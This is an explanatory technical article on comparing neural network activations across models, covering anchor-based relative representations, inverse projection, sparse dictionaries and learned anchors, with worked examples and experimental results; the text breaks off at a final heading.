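# Comparing neural network representations with stored activations: anchor sets and shared dictionaries

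## Why activations from two networks cannot be compared directly

Representation comparison measures how alike two neural networks are internally. A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another, and the last list is the network's answer, such as a score for each kind of object in a picture or a probability for each possible next word. The positions in the last list have a fixed meaning, so two networks' answers can be compared directly, but the positions in the intermediate lists have no fixed meaning. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) warn that neither comparison can replace the other, because networks with similar answers may differ internally, and networks that seem similar internally can give different answers.

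Activation coordinates have no shared meaning across networks, so one family of methods records each network's activations on a common set of inputs and describes that network's other activations relative to those.

### Activations and where researchers read them

An activation, or representation, is the vector a network computes for one input at a chosen point, for example after layer 8 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Klabunde and colleagues stack the activations of N inputs into a matrix with one row per input and one column per coordinate, so comparing two networks means comparing two matrices. Row 17 comes from the same input in both matrices, but column 17 of one has no particular relation to column 17 of the other.

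Language models of the transformer design split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream: the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer has two parts, attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token on its own. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the update for the token at position t in one line:

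r(t, ℓ+1) = r(t, ℓ) + Attn(t, ℓ) + MLP(t, ℓ)

To read the activation "after layer 8", a researcher copies this running total at that point. Attention mixes in the preceding words, so the vector for "bank" after "river" differs from the vector for "bank" after "savings". "The same input in both networks" therefore means the same prompt and the same token position. If the two models split text into tokens differently, the researcher also needs a rule for pairing positions.

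### The same geometry in other coordinates

Suppose two networks each hold three inputs as points in a plane, and the second network's plane is the first's turned by 90 degrees.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
| dog | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| car | (4, −3) | (3, 4) |

The vectors are arranged the same way in networks A and B. In both, cat and dog are 1.4 apart, and cat and car are 6 apart. The cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle) is 0.96 for cat and dog and 0.28 for cat and car in both networks. But comparing coordinates across the networks is misleading. The two vectors for cat have a cosine similarity of 0, as if they were unrelated, and B's vector for car has the same coordinates as A's vector for dog.

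Real networks behave much like this. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same autoencoder (a network that compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs the input from it) several times on images of handwritten digits, using a code of two numbers. Each run arranged the digits in nearly the same pattern, but rotated or reflected. They also compared two published sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 English words and found an average cosine of 0.01 between the two vectors for the same word.

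Two training runs of a transformer need not end up in the same orientation, because a change to the weights can cancel a rotation of the residual stream. The next layer multiplies a residual-stream vector h by a weight matrix W. If a rotation matrix Q turns h into hQ and the weights are changed to QᵀW, the product (hQ)(QᵀW) still equals hW. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) derives this and identifies one obstruction, the normalisation step between the stream and the weights. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) removed the obstruction by using a normaliser that treats all directions alike. They then rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream of a trained model. The loss, about 3.02 nats before the rotation, barely changed, and the difference in loss between two random starts was much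 larger.

The coordinates of a trained transformer are not completely arbitrary, though. The same study set out to explain why certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In Anthropic's 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier coordinates out of 1,280. The study tentatively attributes them to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also treats it as established that training singles out particular axes. A single coordinate can therefore have an unusual statistical profile, but that does not make coordinate 300 of one network the counterpart of coordinate 300 of another.

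The evidence on how far separate training runs differ by a rotation is uneven. *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (2018) found that rotations and reflections aligned independently trained image networks well. For language models, McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rebuilds activations from a few learned directions) on one run of Pythia-70m, a small open model, and applied it to another run. The autoencoder did worse than predicting the average activation. After one fitted rotation, the share of variance it explained came within 0.025 of the share it explained on its own run.

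McCann goes further and calls the rotation uniformly random, which I would not lean on.

The fitted rotation is about as large as a random rotation would be, but a random reshuffling of the coordinates would give the same size. The paper also reports that the learned directions of the two runs match at an average cosine above 0.9, which is hard to reconcile with randomly rotated coordinate systems. It is a single-author preprint on very small models. Its practical finding that one rotation removes most of the mismatch is better supported than the idea that the rotation is random.

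### Changes a comparison may have to ignore

A similarity score is invariant to a change if the change does not affect the score. Klabunde and colleagues list six kinds of change to which researchers commonly want a score to be invariant. These changes differ in how they affect the relations between inputs.

| Change | Effect on each activation x | Cosines between inputs | Distances between inputs |
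|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | swaps coordinates | kept | kept |
| Rotation or reflection | x becomes xQ, with QᵀQ = I | kept | kept |
| Rescaling | x becomes ax, with a > 0 | kept | multiplied by a |
| Shift of the mean | x becomes x + b | changed | kept |
| General linear map | x becomes xA, with A invertible | changed | changed |
| Affine map | x becomes xA + b | changed | changed |

The transformations in the lower rows can change cosine similarity substantially. Adding 10 to the first coordinate of every point in network A raises the cosine between cat and car from 0.28 to 0.91, which is why many methods subtract the mean activation first. Doubling the first coordinate instead, which is a linear map, raises the cosine to 0.75.

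Networks may also differ in width. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so no rotation can turn one network's vectors into the other's. For some scores, the researcher must first bring both sets of activations to a common width. Other scores use the similarities among inputs, which form an N-by-N table for N inputs whatever the network's width.

Raghu and colleagues had earlier argued that a similarity score should ignore every invertible linear map, because the next layer can undo any of them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) showed that such a score gives every pair of networks the same value when the layers are at least as wide as the number of inputs and the activations are linearly independent. For example, with three inputs and three-dimensional activations, some invertible map carries any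 three linearly independent vectors onto any other such three, so the score cannot distinguish one network's activations from another's.

Their other objection is that a score that ignores stretching loses real information, because networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on the directions in which activations spread most. They recommend ignoring only rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, partly because plain gradient descent treats all orientations alike. Adam, the usual optimizer for modern language models, does not, so for those models the recommendation is better treated as a working assumption.

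### Three ways to proceed

Researchers can learn a map from one space to the other. Orthogonal Procrustes, the classic method, takes paired activations X and Y and finds the rotation or reflection R that makes XR as close as possible to Y. In stitching, researchers feed one network's representation into a component trained on another's, often through a small trained adapter, and judge the match by how well the combined network performs. A learned map produces vectors that the second network's later layers can use. However, every pair of networks needs its own map, as Maiorca (2026) points out in the doctoral thesis *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, so comparing ten networks with one another requires maps for 45 pairs.

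Whole-matrix scores such as CKA and SVCCA compare a pair of layers by reducing their two activation matrices to a single number. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, group both with methods that have to learn linear maps. This is accurate for SVCCA, which looks for matching projections of the two spaces, but linear CKA learns no map. It compares the table of similarities among inputs in one network with the same table from the other. With either method, the single number doesn't show which inputs account for a low score, and it can't be used to carry an activation from one network to the other.

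Describing an activation by its similarity to the activations for shared inputs keeps the detail. If dog and car are the reference points and we describe cat by its cosine to each, networks A and B both give (0.96, 0.28). We don't need to find the 90-degree turn between the networks, because each description uses only that network's own vectors. The two lists line up because their entries refer to the same pictures or sentences in the same order, even though each network has its own vectors for them. Moschella and colleagues build their relative representations this way.

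An eleventh network then needs one more set of stored activations and no new maps. This advantage comes from how the method uses shared inputs, since learned maps and whole-matrix scores also depend on them. But a list of similarities is in new coordinates, so the original networks' later layers cannot use it without further work. The lists also match only if the networks preserve the relations being recorded. Moschella and colleagues state this as their core assumption, that changing the training run does not change the angles between activations.

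### Dictionaries and sparse codes

Besides similarities, a dictionary offers another way to relate an activation to stored ones. A dictionary D is a set of vectors, called atoms, that are combined to rebuild other activations. The sparse code of an activation x is the list of coefficients a that makes aD as close as possible to x when only a small, fixed number of them can be nonzero.

With cat, dog and car as atoms, an activation at (7, 7) in network A is cat plus dog, so its code is (1, 1, 0). The matching point in network B, (−7, 7), is also cat plus dog, so it has the same code. An exact code stays the same when any linear map is applied to both the activation and the atoms, even if the map changes angles. Real codes are approximate, and the procedure that picks the atoms usually uses angles, so real codes are only partly robust to linear maps.

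When a dictionary's atoms are stored activations, each atom is labelled by the input it came from. In a language model, the label is the prompt and the token position. Leask and colleagues build their ITDA dictionaries this way and compare networks by which labels the networks' dictionaries share.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its atoms, the directions it uses to rebuild an activation. Its encoder computes a list f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), where σ keeps the entries non-negative and mostly zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the number or size of active entries. Researchers hope that each learned direction stands for one recognisable feature of the text. The directions have no labels, so researchers have to work out what each one means from the inputs that activate it. If directions are learned separately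 on two networks, nothing in the training matches those from one network to those from the other.

### What the comparisons are for

One use of comparing networks is to find out whether training runs converge on the same internal arrangement. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge as they become more capable, even across text and images. The answer depends on the similarity measure. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected the scores for the similarity expected by chance. The rise of CKA and SVCCA scores with model size then largely disappeared, but agreement between models on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours still increased. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the disappearance can come from the way the correction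 handles the best match over many layers, and they consider global convergence an open question.

Untrained networks can have a high similarity score. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between randomly initialised language models and 0.612 between trained ones.

A more modest use of similarity scores is matching layers between networks, where the right answer is partly known. If two copies of a network differ only in their random initialization, layer 5 of one should resemble layer 5 of the other more than it resembles layer 9, and a score that isn't higher for the matching layers is suspect. Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to match layers across random initializations and across widths. They also found that networks trained on different image collections were similar in their early layers but not in their later ones.

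Researchers also want to know what fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, has changed. The two networks start from the same weights, so their coordinates may stay close. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which some SAEs transferred from a base model to its fine-tuned version. They suggest looking for worrying changes such as increased sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but they left that experiment to future work.

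## Describing an activation by its similarity to anchor inputs

Moschella and colleagues, who proposed relative representations in 2022, call the shared reference inputs anchors. Later researchers have used learned anchors or other similarity functions, but they still often compare against the first version. For example, *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) uses random anchors with cosine similarity as the baseline in all its experiments.

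### The procedure

1. Choose k anchor inputs a₁, …, a_k and fix their order.
2. Run each network on the anchors and store the activations.
3. For any other input, compute the cosine between its activation and each stored anchor activation of the same network, and list the k cosines in order.

If e(x) is the activation that a network computes for input x, its relative representation is

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k))), where cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

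If the rows of a matrix X are the inputs' activations and the rows of A are the anchors' activations, all scaled to length 1, then the rows of XAᵀ are the inputs' relative representations. Each row has k entries, one per anchor, however wide the network is.

The method has no parameters to train. In the original experiments, Moschella and colleagues mostly drew the anchors at random. For classification tasks, they advise taking some from every class.

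### What changes the list and what does not

Suppose an activation x is (0.6, 0.8) and the anchors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity between x and each anchor equals their dot product. The two similarities are 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so the relative representation of x is (0.6, 0.96).

Rotating the whole plane by 90 degrees moves the activation to (−0.8, 0.6) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The dot products are still 0.6 and 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

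This holds for every rotation, reflection and rescaling. Suppose a second network turns each activation x of the first into cxQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection, so that QQᵀ = I, and c is a positive number. The anchors are activations too, so an anchor a becomes caQ. The dot product of the two new vectors is

(cxQ)(caQ)ᵀ = c² x QQᵀ aᵀ = c² (x · a).

Setting a equal to x in the same line shows that cxQ has length c‖x‖, and caQ has length c‖a‖ for the same reason. Dividing the dot product by both lengths cancels c² and leaves cos(x, a), so no entry of the list changes.

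The proof still works if the factor c differs from one input to the next, because a cosine ignores the length of each vector separately. Q also need not be square. A wider network can represent the same arrangement of vectors in extra coordinates, and QQᵀ = I still holds.

A shift of the mean does change the list. Adding the same vector b to x and a turns their dot product into

(x + b) · (a + b) = x · a + x · b + a · b + b · b,

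and the lengths change as well. With b = (1, 0), the activation in the example becomes (1.6, 0.8), the anchors become (2, 0) and (1.8, 0.6), and the list goes from (0.6, 0.96) to about (0.89, 0.99). As b grows, every cosine approaches 1 and the lists of different inputs become hard to tell apart. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation inside networks to keep activations centred near zero, which is an assumption worth checking on each network.

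### Anchors that come in pairs, and anchors from elsewhere

The two networks can receive different anchor inputs if the inputs are paired by meaning, such as a sentence and its translation or a photograph and its caption. These pairs are called parallel anchors. With translated sentences, an English model processes the English half of each pair and a Spanish model processes the Spanish half. If the seventh pair is "The museum opens at nine" and "El museo abre a las nueve", the seventh entry for an English text is its cosine similarity to the English sentence, and the seventh entry for a Spanish text is its cosine similarity to the Spanish one. Only the anchors need partners, so the texts being compared can exist in only one language.

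Good pairs can be scarce. WikiMatrix, a collection of matching sentences extracted from Wikipedia, has about 2.3 million English sentences with a Spanish counterpart, but Moschella and colleagues found only 3,338 that also have counterparts in French and Japanese. *ReLATE* (2026) reviews follow-ups, including a method that starts from a small set of known pairs and estimates more.

Anchors can also come from outside the task's data. Moschella and colleagues call these out-of-domain anchors, and in one experiment they describe product reviews by their similarity to Wikipedia sentences. An anchor is only a reference point, so it does not have to resemble the inputs being described, but the network must be able to process it sensibly. A language model trained on general text can process an encyclopedia sentence, whereas a network trained only on handwritten digits would probably give a photograph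 an activation that varies from one training run to the next.

### The word-embedding experiment

The clearest test of the idea uses FastText and Word2Vec vectors for the same roughly 20,000 words as before. The two sets of vectors were trained on different text. Moschella and colleagues chose 300 shared words at random as anchors, to match the 300 dimensions of the original vectors. They then replaced each word's vector with its 300 cosine similarities to the anchor vectors from the same set, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

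They then tested whether a word's list from one set could stand in for its list from the other. Take "river", with FastText as the source and Word2Vec as the target. The experiment used three measures:

- **Cosine** compares the two lists for "river" directly.
- **Mean reciprocal rank** sorts the Word2Vec words by how close their lists are to the FastText list for "river". The score is 1 if "river" comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on, averaged over all words.
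- **Neighbourhood Jaccard** takes the FastText list for "river" and finds the ten closest words in FastText and the ten closest in Word2Vec. The score is the number of words in both groups divided by the number of distinct words in the two together.

| Coordinates | Source → target | Jaccard | Mean reciprocal rank | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | FastText → Word2Vec | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
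| Raw | Word2Vec → FastText | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Relative | FastText → Word2Vec | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Relative | Word2Vec → FastText | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the most impressive figure. A word scores 1 if it ranks first and at most 0.5 otherwise, so an average of 0.94 means that for at least 88% of the words, the top match among some 20,000 candidates was the word itself. An average of 0.98 means this was true for at least 96%.

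The Jaccard score of 0.34 means that the neighbourhoods overlap by 34% on average. Maiorca, a co-author of the original paper, gives this reading in his thesis, correcting the paper's statement that the neighbourhoods match exactly 34% of the time. With ten neighbours on each side, a score of 0.34 corresponds to about five shared words, and 0.39 to between five and six.

The zeros for raw coordinates also need care. A raw FastText vector placed among the Word2Vec vectors lands near unrelated words, so a score near zero is what we should expect even if both sets arrange the words identically. Had the experiment compared each word's neighbours within its own set, the raw vectors could have shown an overlap without any anchors. The zeros therefore show that the coordinates are incompatible, and tell us nothing about how differently the two sets arrange their words. (The thesis describes the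 Jaccard measure in this second way, but that version would give the same score in both directions. The unequal scores fit the formula in the original paper, which looks up one list in both sets.)

The cosine of 0.86 is less informative than it seems, because lists for different inputs can also be close to each other. In the same test on two image networks, the cosine was 0.97 but the mean reciprocal rank was only about 0.3.

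Rewriting the vectors also distorts the arrangement within each set. Maiorca reports that the similarities between words before and after rewriting have a correlation of 0.79 in FastText and 0.78 in Word2Vec. The similarities change because the dot product of the lists for two activations x and y of length 1 is xAᵀAyᵀ, which is proportional to x · y for every pair only when the anchors cover all directions evenly. When many anchors point roughly the same way, that direction counts for more in the lists than in the original vectors.

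### Using one network's classifier on another

If two networks give each input nearly the same list of similarities to the anchors, a classifier trained on one network's lists should also work on the other's. Moschella and colleagues call this reuse zero-shot stitching because nobody trains an adapter or adjusts the classifier for the second network.

Their cross-lingual experiment used four versions of RoBERTa, a transformer, each trained on text in a different language (English, Spanish, French or Japanese). The researchers represented each Amazon review by the final-layer activation for the special token at the start of the text. They trained a classifier to predict whether a review's star rating was high or low, using relative representations of reviews in one language. Then they tested it on relative representations of reviews in another language, computed with that language's model.

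The experiment used two sets of parallel anchors, one of English reviews and their machine translations and the other a random sample of 768 WikiMatrix sentences. The table gives F1 scores for the classifier trained on English reviews. F1 combines the share of a class's members that a classifier finds with the share of its guesses for that class that are right. Random guessing here would score about 50.

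| Language of the reviews | Raw activations | Translated reviews as anchors | Wikipedia sentences as anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 |

Switching to relative representations lowered the English score by about one point, but it let a classifier trained only on English reviews score 82.8 on Spanish ones. Results on Japanese reviews were much weaker.

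Both anchor sets beat raw activations on eleven of the twelve pairings of different languages. The exception was a classifier trained on Japanese and given French reviews, where raw activations scored 66.5, Wikipedia anchors 63.9 and translated reviews 76.5. Translated reviews did better than Wikipedia sentences on ten of the twelve pairings. Anchors from another domain therefore work, but usually less well than anchors from the same domain.

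In a harder version of the task, where the classifier predicts the exact number of stars, Moschella and colleagues also tested XLM-R, a single model trained on many languages. With XLM-R's raw activations, the English-trained classifier scored 59.6 on Spanish reviews and 58.0 on Japanese ones. The stitched single-language models, with translated anchors, scored 51.7 and 37.3. Converting XLM-R's activations to relative form lowered its scores to 52.8 and 48.5. So anchors are useful for connecting separately trained networks, but they do not help and can hurt when one model already puts both languages in a shared space.

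Stitching also worked between English language models, including ELECTRA, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the type of answer they call for, stitched classifiers averaged an F1 of 75.9 with relative representations and 21.5 with raw activations. A relative classifier used with its own network scored 88.1. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, the stitched relative classifiers averaged 80.5, but their scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

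Researchers have since used relative representations to combine the next-word predictions of different language models and to reuse parts of game-playing and control systems, according to *ReLATE*.

### Returning to the other network's coordinates

A network's own later layers cannot take a list of cosines as input, so zero-shot stitching requires training the receiving component on relative representations at least once. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) points out this practical drawback and instead fits a direct map between the two networks. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, convert the list back into an activation of the second network.

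Suppose the target network is the one from the worked example whose plane is turned by 90 degrees, with anchors (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). We have only the list (0.6, 0.96) from the source network and want the matching vector (y₁, y₂) in the target network. The first entry gives y₂ = 0.6. The second gives −0.6y₁ + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, so y₁ = −0.8. The answer, (−0.8, 0.6), is the original activation turned by 90 degrees, and we found it without using the angle.

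In general, let A_s and A_t hold the unit-length anchor activations of the source and target networks. The method computes

Ŷ = X A_sᵀ (A_tᵀ)⁺,

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which gives the exact solution if there is one and the closest fit otherwise. The full procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract the mean from the source activations and scale them to length 1.
2. Compute their cosines to the source anchors.
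3. Solve for the target vectors using the target anchors.
4. Restore a typical length and the mean, both estimated from the anchors.

The method still uses a linear map from one network to the other, the product A_sᵀ(A_tᵀ)⁺, but each factor of that product depends on only one network. Ten networks therefore need only ten pseudo-inverses.

The last step involves guessing the activation's length, because cosines discard it. Maiorca and colleagues argue that a wrong length hardly affects which class a classifier predicts. If the final layer only multiplies by a weight matrix, making its input longer raises the classifier's confidence but leaves the top class the same. The top class can change if the layer also adds a constant, as Maiorca's thesis acknowledges, so the researchers also rescaled activations at different layers of RoBERTa. They found accuracy largely insensitive to positive rescaling.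 A use that depends on an activation's exact length would need a separate check.

### When the inversion fails

The inversion can recover every activation with d coordinates only if the target anchors include d linearly independent vectors. With fewer, the pseudo-inverse recovers only the part of the activation that lies in the anchors' span. For example, with the single anchor (1, 0), the activations (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have the list (0.6), so the list doesn't determine which activation produced it.

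Even d independent anchors are not enough if some are nearly parallel, because a small error in a cosine can then cause a large error in the recovered vector. Suppose we keep the target anchor (0, 1) and replace the other with (−0.02, 0.9998), which points almost the same way. For the target vector (−0.8, 0.6), the second cosine is now about 0.616. If the source network gives 0.606, an error of 0.01, solving as before gives y₁ = −0.3 instead of −0.8. With the original anchors, the same error would have moved y₁ by less than 0.02.

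Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. The condition number of the anchor matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, and it limits how much the inversion can magnify a relative error. It is 3 for the original pair of anchors and about 100 for the nearly parallel pair. There is always some error, because two real networks never give exactly the same cosines.

Randomly chosen anchors are often strongly correlated, much more so than random vectors in hundreds of dimensions would be, because activations occupy only a small part of the space. Maiorca and colleagues therefore prune the anchors. They start from one anchor and repeatedly add the one least aligned with those already chosen, counting opposite directions as aligned, until the remaining anchors are all too similar to those chosen. Because pruning discards information, they repeat it from several random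 starts, invert with each subset and average the results.

They tested the method on translated sentences, using the same four single-language RoBERTa models. After conversion into the English model's coordinates, Spanish, French and Japanese activations had an average cosine of 0.97 with those of the matching English sentences, up from about zero. But activations of different English sentences have an average cosine of 0.93 with one another, so 0.97 is weak evidence that the method recovers the meaning of a particular sentence.

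The stitching results are more convincing, because a classifier has to tell inputs apart. Maiorca and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on each text network's own activations, then gave them converted activations from the other networks. On TREC, average accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.22 for unconverted activations and 0.87 for classifiers used with their own network. On N24News, a collection of news articles, the corresponding figures were 0.55, 0.05 and 0.70. On both datasets, conversion recovered most of the accuracy lost by switching networks, but accuracy remained about 15 percentage points lower than when classifiers were used with their own network.

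On TREC, they also varied how strictly they pruned the anchors. Accuracy was highest with few anchors and a low condition number, so adding anchors can make the inversion worse if the new ones mostly repeat directions already in the set.

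## Choosing the anchors and the similarity function

Building relative representations requires choosing anchor inputs and a similarity function, usually random anchors and cosine similarity. In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues replaced both and got much better transfer between networks, but changing only the similarity function often made results worse.

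### Coverage, redundancy and the number of anchors

Anchors cover the space well if inputs that differ in a way that matters also differ in their similarity to at least some anchors. A truck and a ship might have nearly the same list of similarities if every anchor were a photograph of an animal. An anchor is redundant if we can work out an input's similarity to it from the input's similarities to the other anchors. Moschella and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, using a single anchor, or repeating one anchor many times, collapses the representation.

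Suppose all vectors have length 1 and the third anchor is a combination of the first two, a₃ = αa₁ + βa₂. Then for every activation x,

x · a₃ = α(x · a₁) + β(x · a₂),

so the third entry of the list follows from the other two. In the earlier example, the activation (0.6, 0.8) had the list (0.6, 0.96) for the anchors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Adding the anchor (0, 1) gives a third entry of 0.8, but we could have computed it without the activation. Because (0, 1) equals (0.8, 0.6) minus 0.8 times (1, 0), all divided by 0.6, the entry has to be (0.96 − 0.8 × 0.6) / 0.6 = 0.8.

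If a network's activations have d coordinates, at most d anchors can be linearly independent. Anchors beyond those add similarity scores but no information about the activation. They can still help when comparing two networks, because the cosines never match exactly and overlapping measurements can average out some of the differences.

The number of anchors a task needs has to be found by experiment. Moschella and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising as they added anchors when they used a frozen image transformer on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. When they trained a graph network together with its relative representations, more anchors did not always help, and some runs collapsed.

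They also suspected that too few anchors explained their weakest results on CIFAR-100, which involved RexNet. This convolutional network has 1,280 coordinates and was the only one in the test with more coordinates than anchors. It was also the only one of the four that wasn't a transformer, so the architecture could be the cause instead. Svendsen and colleagues later got good results on RexNet with only 300 anchors, which makes it less likely that the number of anchors was the main problem.

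Linking images to text can take far more anchors. ASIF, which matches photographs with captions through their similarities to known photograph–caption pairs, uses 1.6 million pairs. *Representation Alignment from a Few Paired Data via Distilled Optimal Transport* (2026) reports that with 10,000 pairs, ASIF reaches only 18% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The paper attributes this to ASIF handling each query separately, which requires a collection dense enough to contain a close neighbour for every query.

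### Selecting anchors from the data

Random sampling needs no computation, but it can miss small groups. If a class makes up 1% of the data, 100 random anchors miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sampling from every class prevents that, but it requires class labels and doesn't spread the anchors within a class.

Two other methods use the geometry of the activations. K-means clustering divides them into k groups and places a centre at the mean of each. A centre is not an input, so Moschella and colleagues use the input closest to it as the anchor. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the input farthest from its nearest chosen anchor. Maiorca and colleagues use this rule to prune anchors. In an appendix, Moschella and colleagues compare both methods with random sampling on the word-vector test described earlier and on two image transformers, ViT-base and ViT-small. The table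 gives the score in each direction.

| Anchors | Words: neighbourhood Jaccard | Words: mean reciprocal rank | Images: mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.27 / 0.30 |
| Closest to k-means centres | 0.35 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Farthest-point | 0.34 / 0.41 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.37 / 0.39 |
| From the 1,000 most frequent words | 0.27 / 0.35 | 0.84 / 0.97 | not tested |

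For words, the choice among the first three methods hardly matters. In Moschella and colleagues' table, k-means has a slightly better Jaccard score than farthest-point sampling in one direction, although they write that farthest-point sampling scores best everywhere. Using frequent words as anchors does worse, even though the researchers skipped the 400 most frequent, mostly words like "the" and "of". For images, farthest-point sampling raises the mean reciprocal rank by about 0.1, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.01. The researchers suggest that k-means does less well because it favours dense regions.

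K-means and farthest-point sampling both measure spread within a single network, and anchors that are far apart in one network may be close together in another. ITDA's rule has a similar limitation because it adds an input when the stored activations reconstruct it poorly in one network, and they may reconstruct it well in another.

An average of several inputs can stand in for the k-means centre itself. Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization*, build what they call prototypical anchors:

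1. Run k-means on one network's activations, with one cluster per anchor.
2. Pick five inputs at random from each cluster.
3. In every network, average that network's own activations for the five inputs.

The networks share only the inputs, so each can compute its own anchors. The researchers tested the method on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes. They converted activations between pretrained image networks and measured how well the receiving network's classifier worked on them. Prototypical anchors beat random ones in almost every test. But the researchers didn't test single inputs from the same clusters as anchors, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from clustering and how much from averaging.

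### Learning the anchors

Svendsen and colleagues also average inputs, but they learn the weights. Their method, PARAM, takes a set of K inputs that every network has processed and computes network i's anchors as

Aᵢ = P Xᵢ.

Here Xᵢ holds network i's activations for the K inputs, and P has one row of weights per anchor. The weights in each row are positive and add up to 1, and every network uses the same P.

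Such mixtures match across networks just as well as single inputs do. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, an anchor that is half cat and half dog is (3.5, 3.5) in network A and (−3.5, 3.5) in network B, which is the same point rotated by 90 degrees. In general, if each activation x in one network corresponds to xM + c in the other, for a fixed matrix M and vector c, the same formula maps any weighted average of activations whose weights add up to 1.

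Training leaves the networks alone and adjusts only P. It minimises a weighted sum of four penalties:

- **Coverage** is large when activations lie far from their closest anchors.
- **Orthogonality** is the average squared cosine between different anchors, so it is large when anchors are redundant.
- **Length** pushes every anchor towards length 1.
- **Alignment** is large when an input's list in one network is no closer to its own list in another network than to the lists of other inputs.

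The researchers compute the first three within each network, after the whitening step described below. Their PARAM Single version uses only these three, and PARAM Multi adds the alignment penalty.

They argue that averaging makes anchors more stable. If each activation has independent, network-specific noise, averaging K inputs equally reduces the noise's standard deviation by a factor of √K. But if every anchor weighted the same K inputs equally, all the anchors would be identical. Keeping them distinct requires unequal weights, which reduce the noise less.

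PARAM also needs many more shared inputs than random sampling. On CIFAR-100, its performance levelled off at 5,000 to 10,000 shared inputs, while 300 random anchors require only 300. But adding another network requires no further training, because P already fixes how to mix its activations. *ReLATE* instead learns the anchors as free vectors in each network's space. These anchors can lie anywhere in that space, but each new network needs its own.

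### What cosine discards and what disturbs it

Cosine similarity ignores the length of activation vectors. This is useful when differences in length are an accident of training, but it discards information when length is meaningful. Svendsen and colleagues cite earlier work that links an activation's length to the network's confidence.

Ignoring length also makes cosine unreliable for activations near the origin. For example, the activation (0.01, 0) and the anchor (1, 0) have a cosine of 1. Adding noise of (0, 0.01) to the activation turns it by 45 degrees and lowers the cosine to 0.71. Adding the same noise to an activation of (1, 0) lowers the cosine by only 0.00005.

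As shown earlier, a shifted mean also changes cosine similarity. For example, adding (3, 0) to the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.95. Subtracting each network's own mean (centring) solves this.

Activations are anisotropic when they spread far more in a few directions than in the rest, and centring does not fix this. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If a second network stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 10, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine rises to 0.98. According to Svendsen and colleagues, strong anisotropy is common in transformers, and it makes the cosines between many inputs nearly equal.

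How much a network's design determines the cosines between its activations also depends on where we read them. An attention layer compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot products. If we double two coordinates in every key and halve the same two in every query, the dot products and the network's output stay the same, but the cosines between keys change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that such uneven rescaling is still possible in models with rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order. Cosines between keys therefore depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

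### Alternatives to cosine

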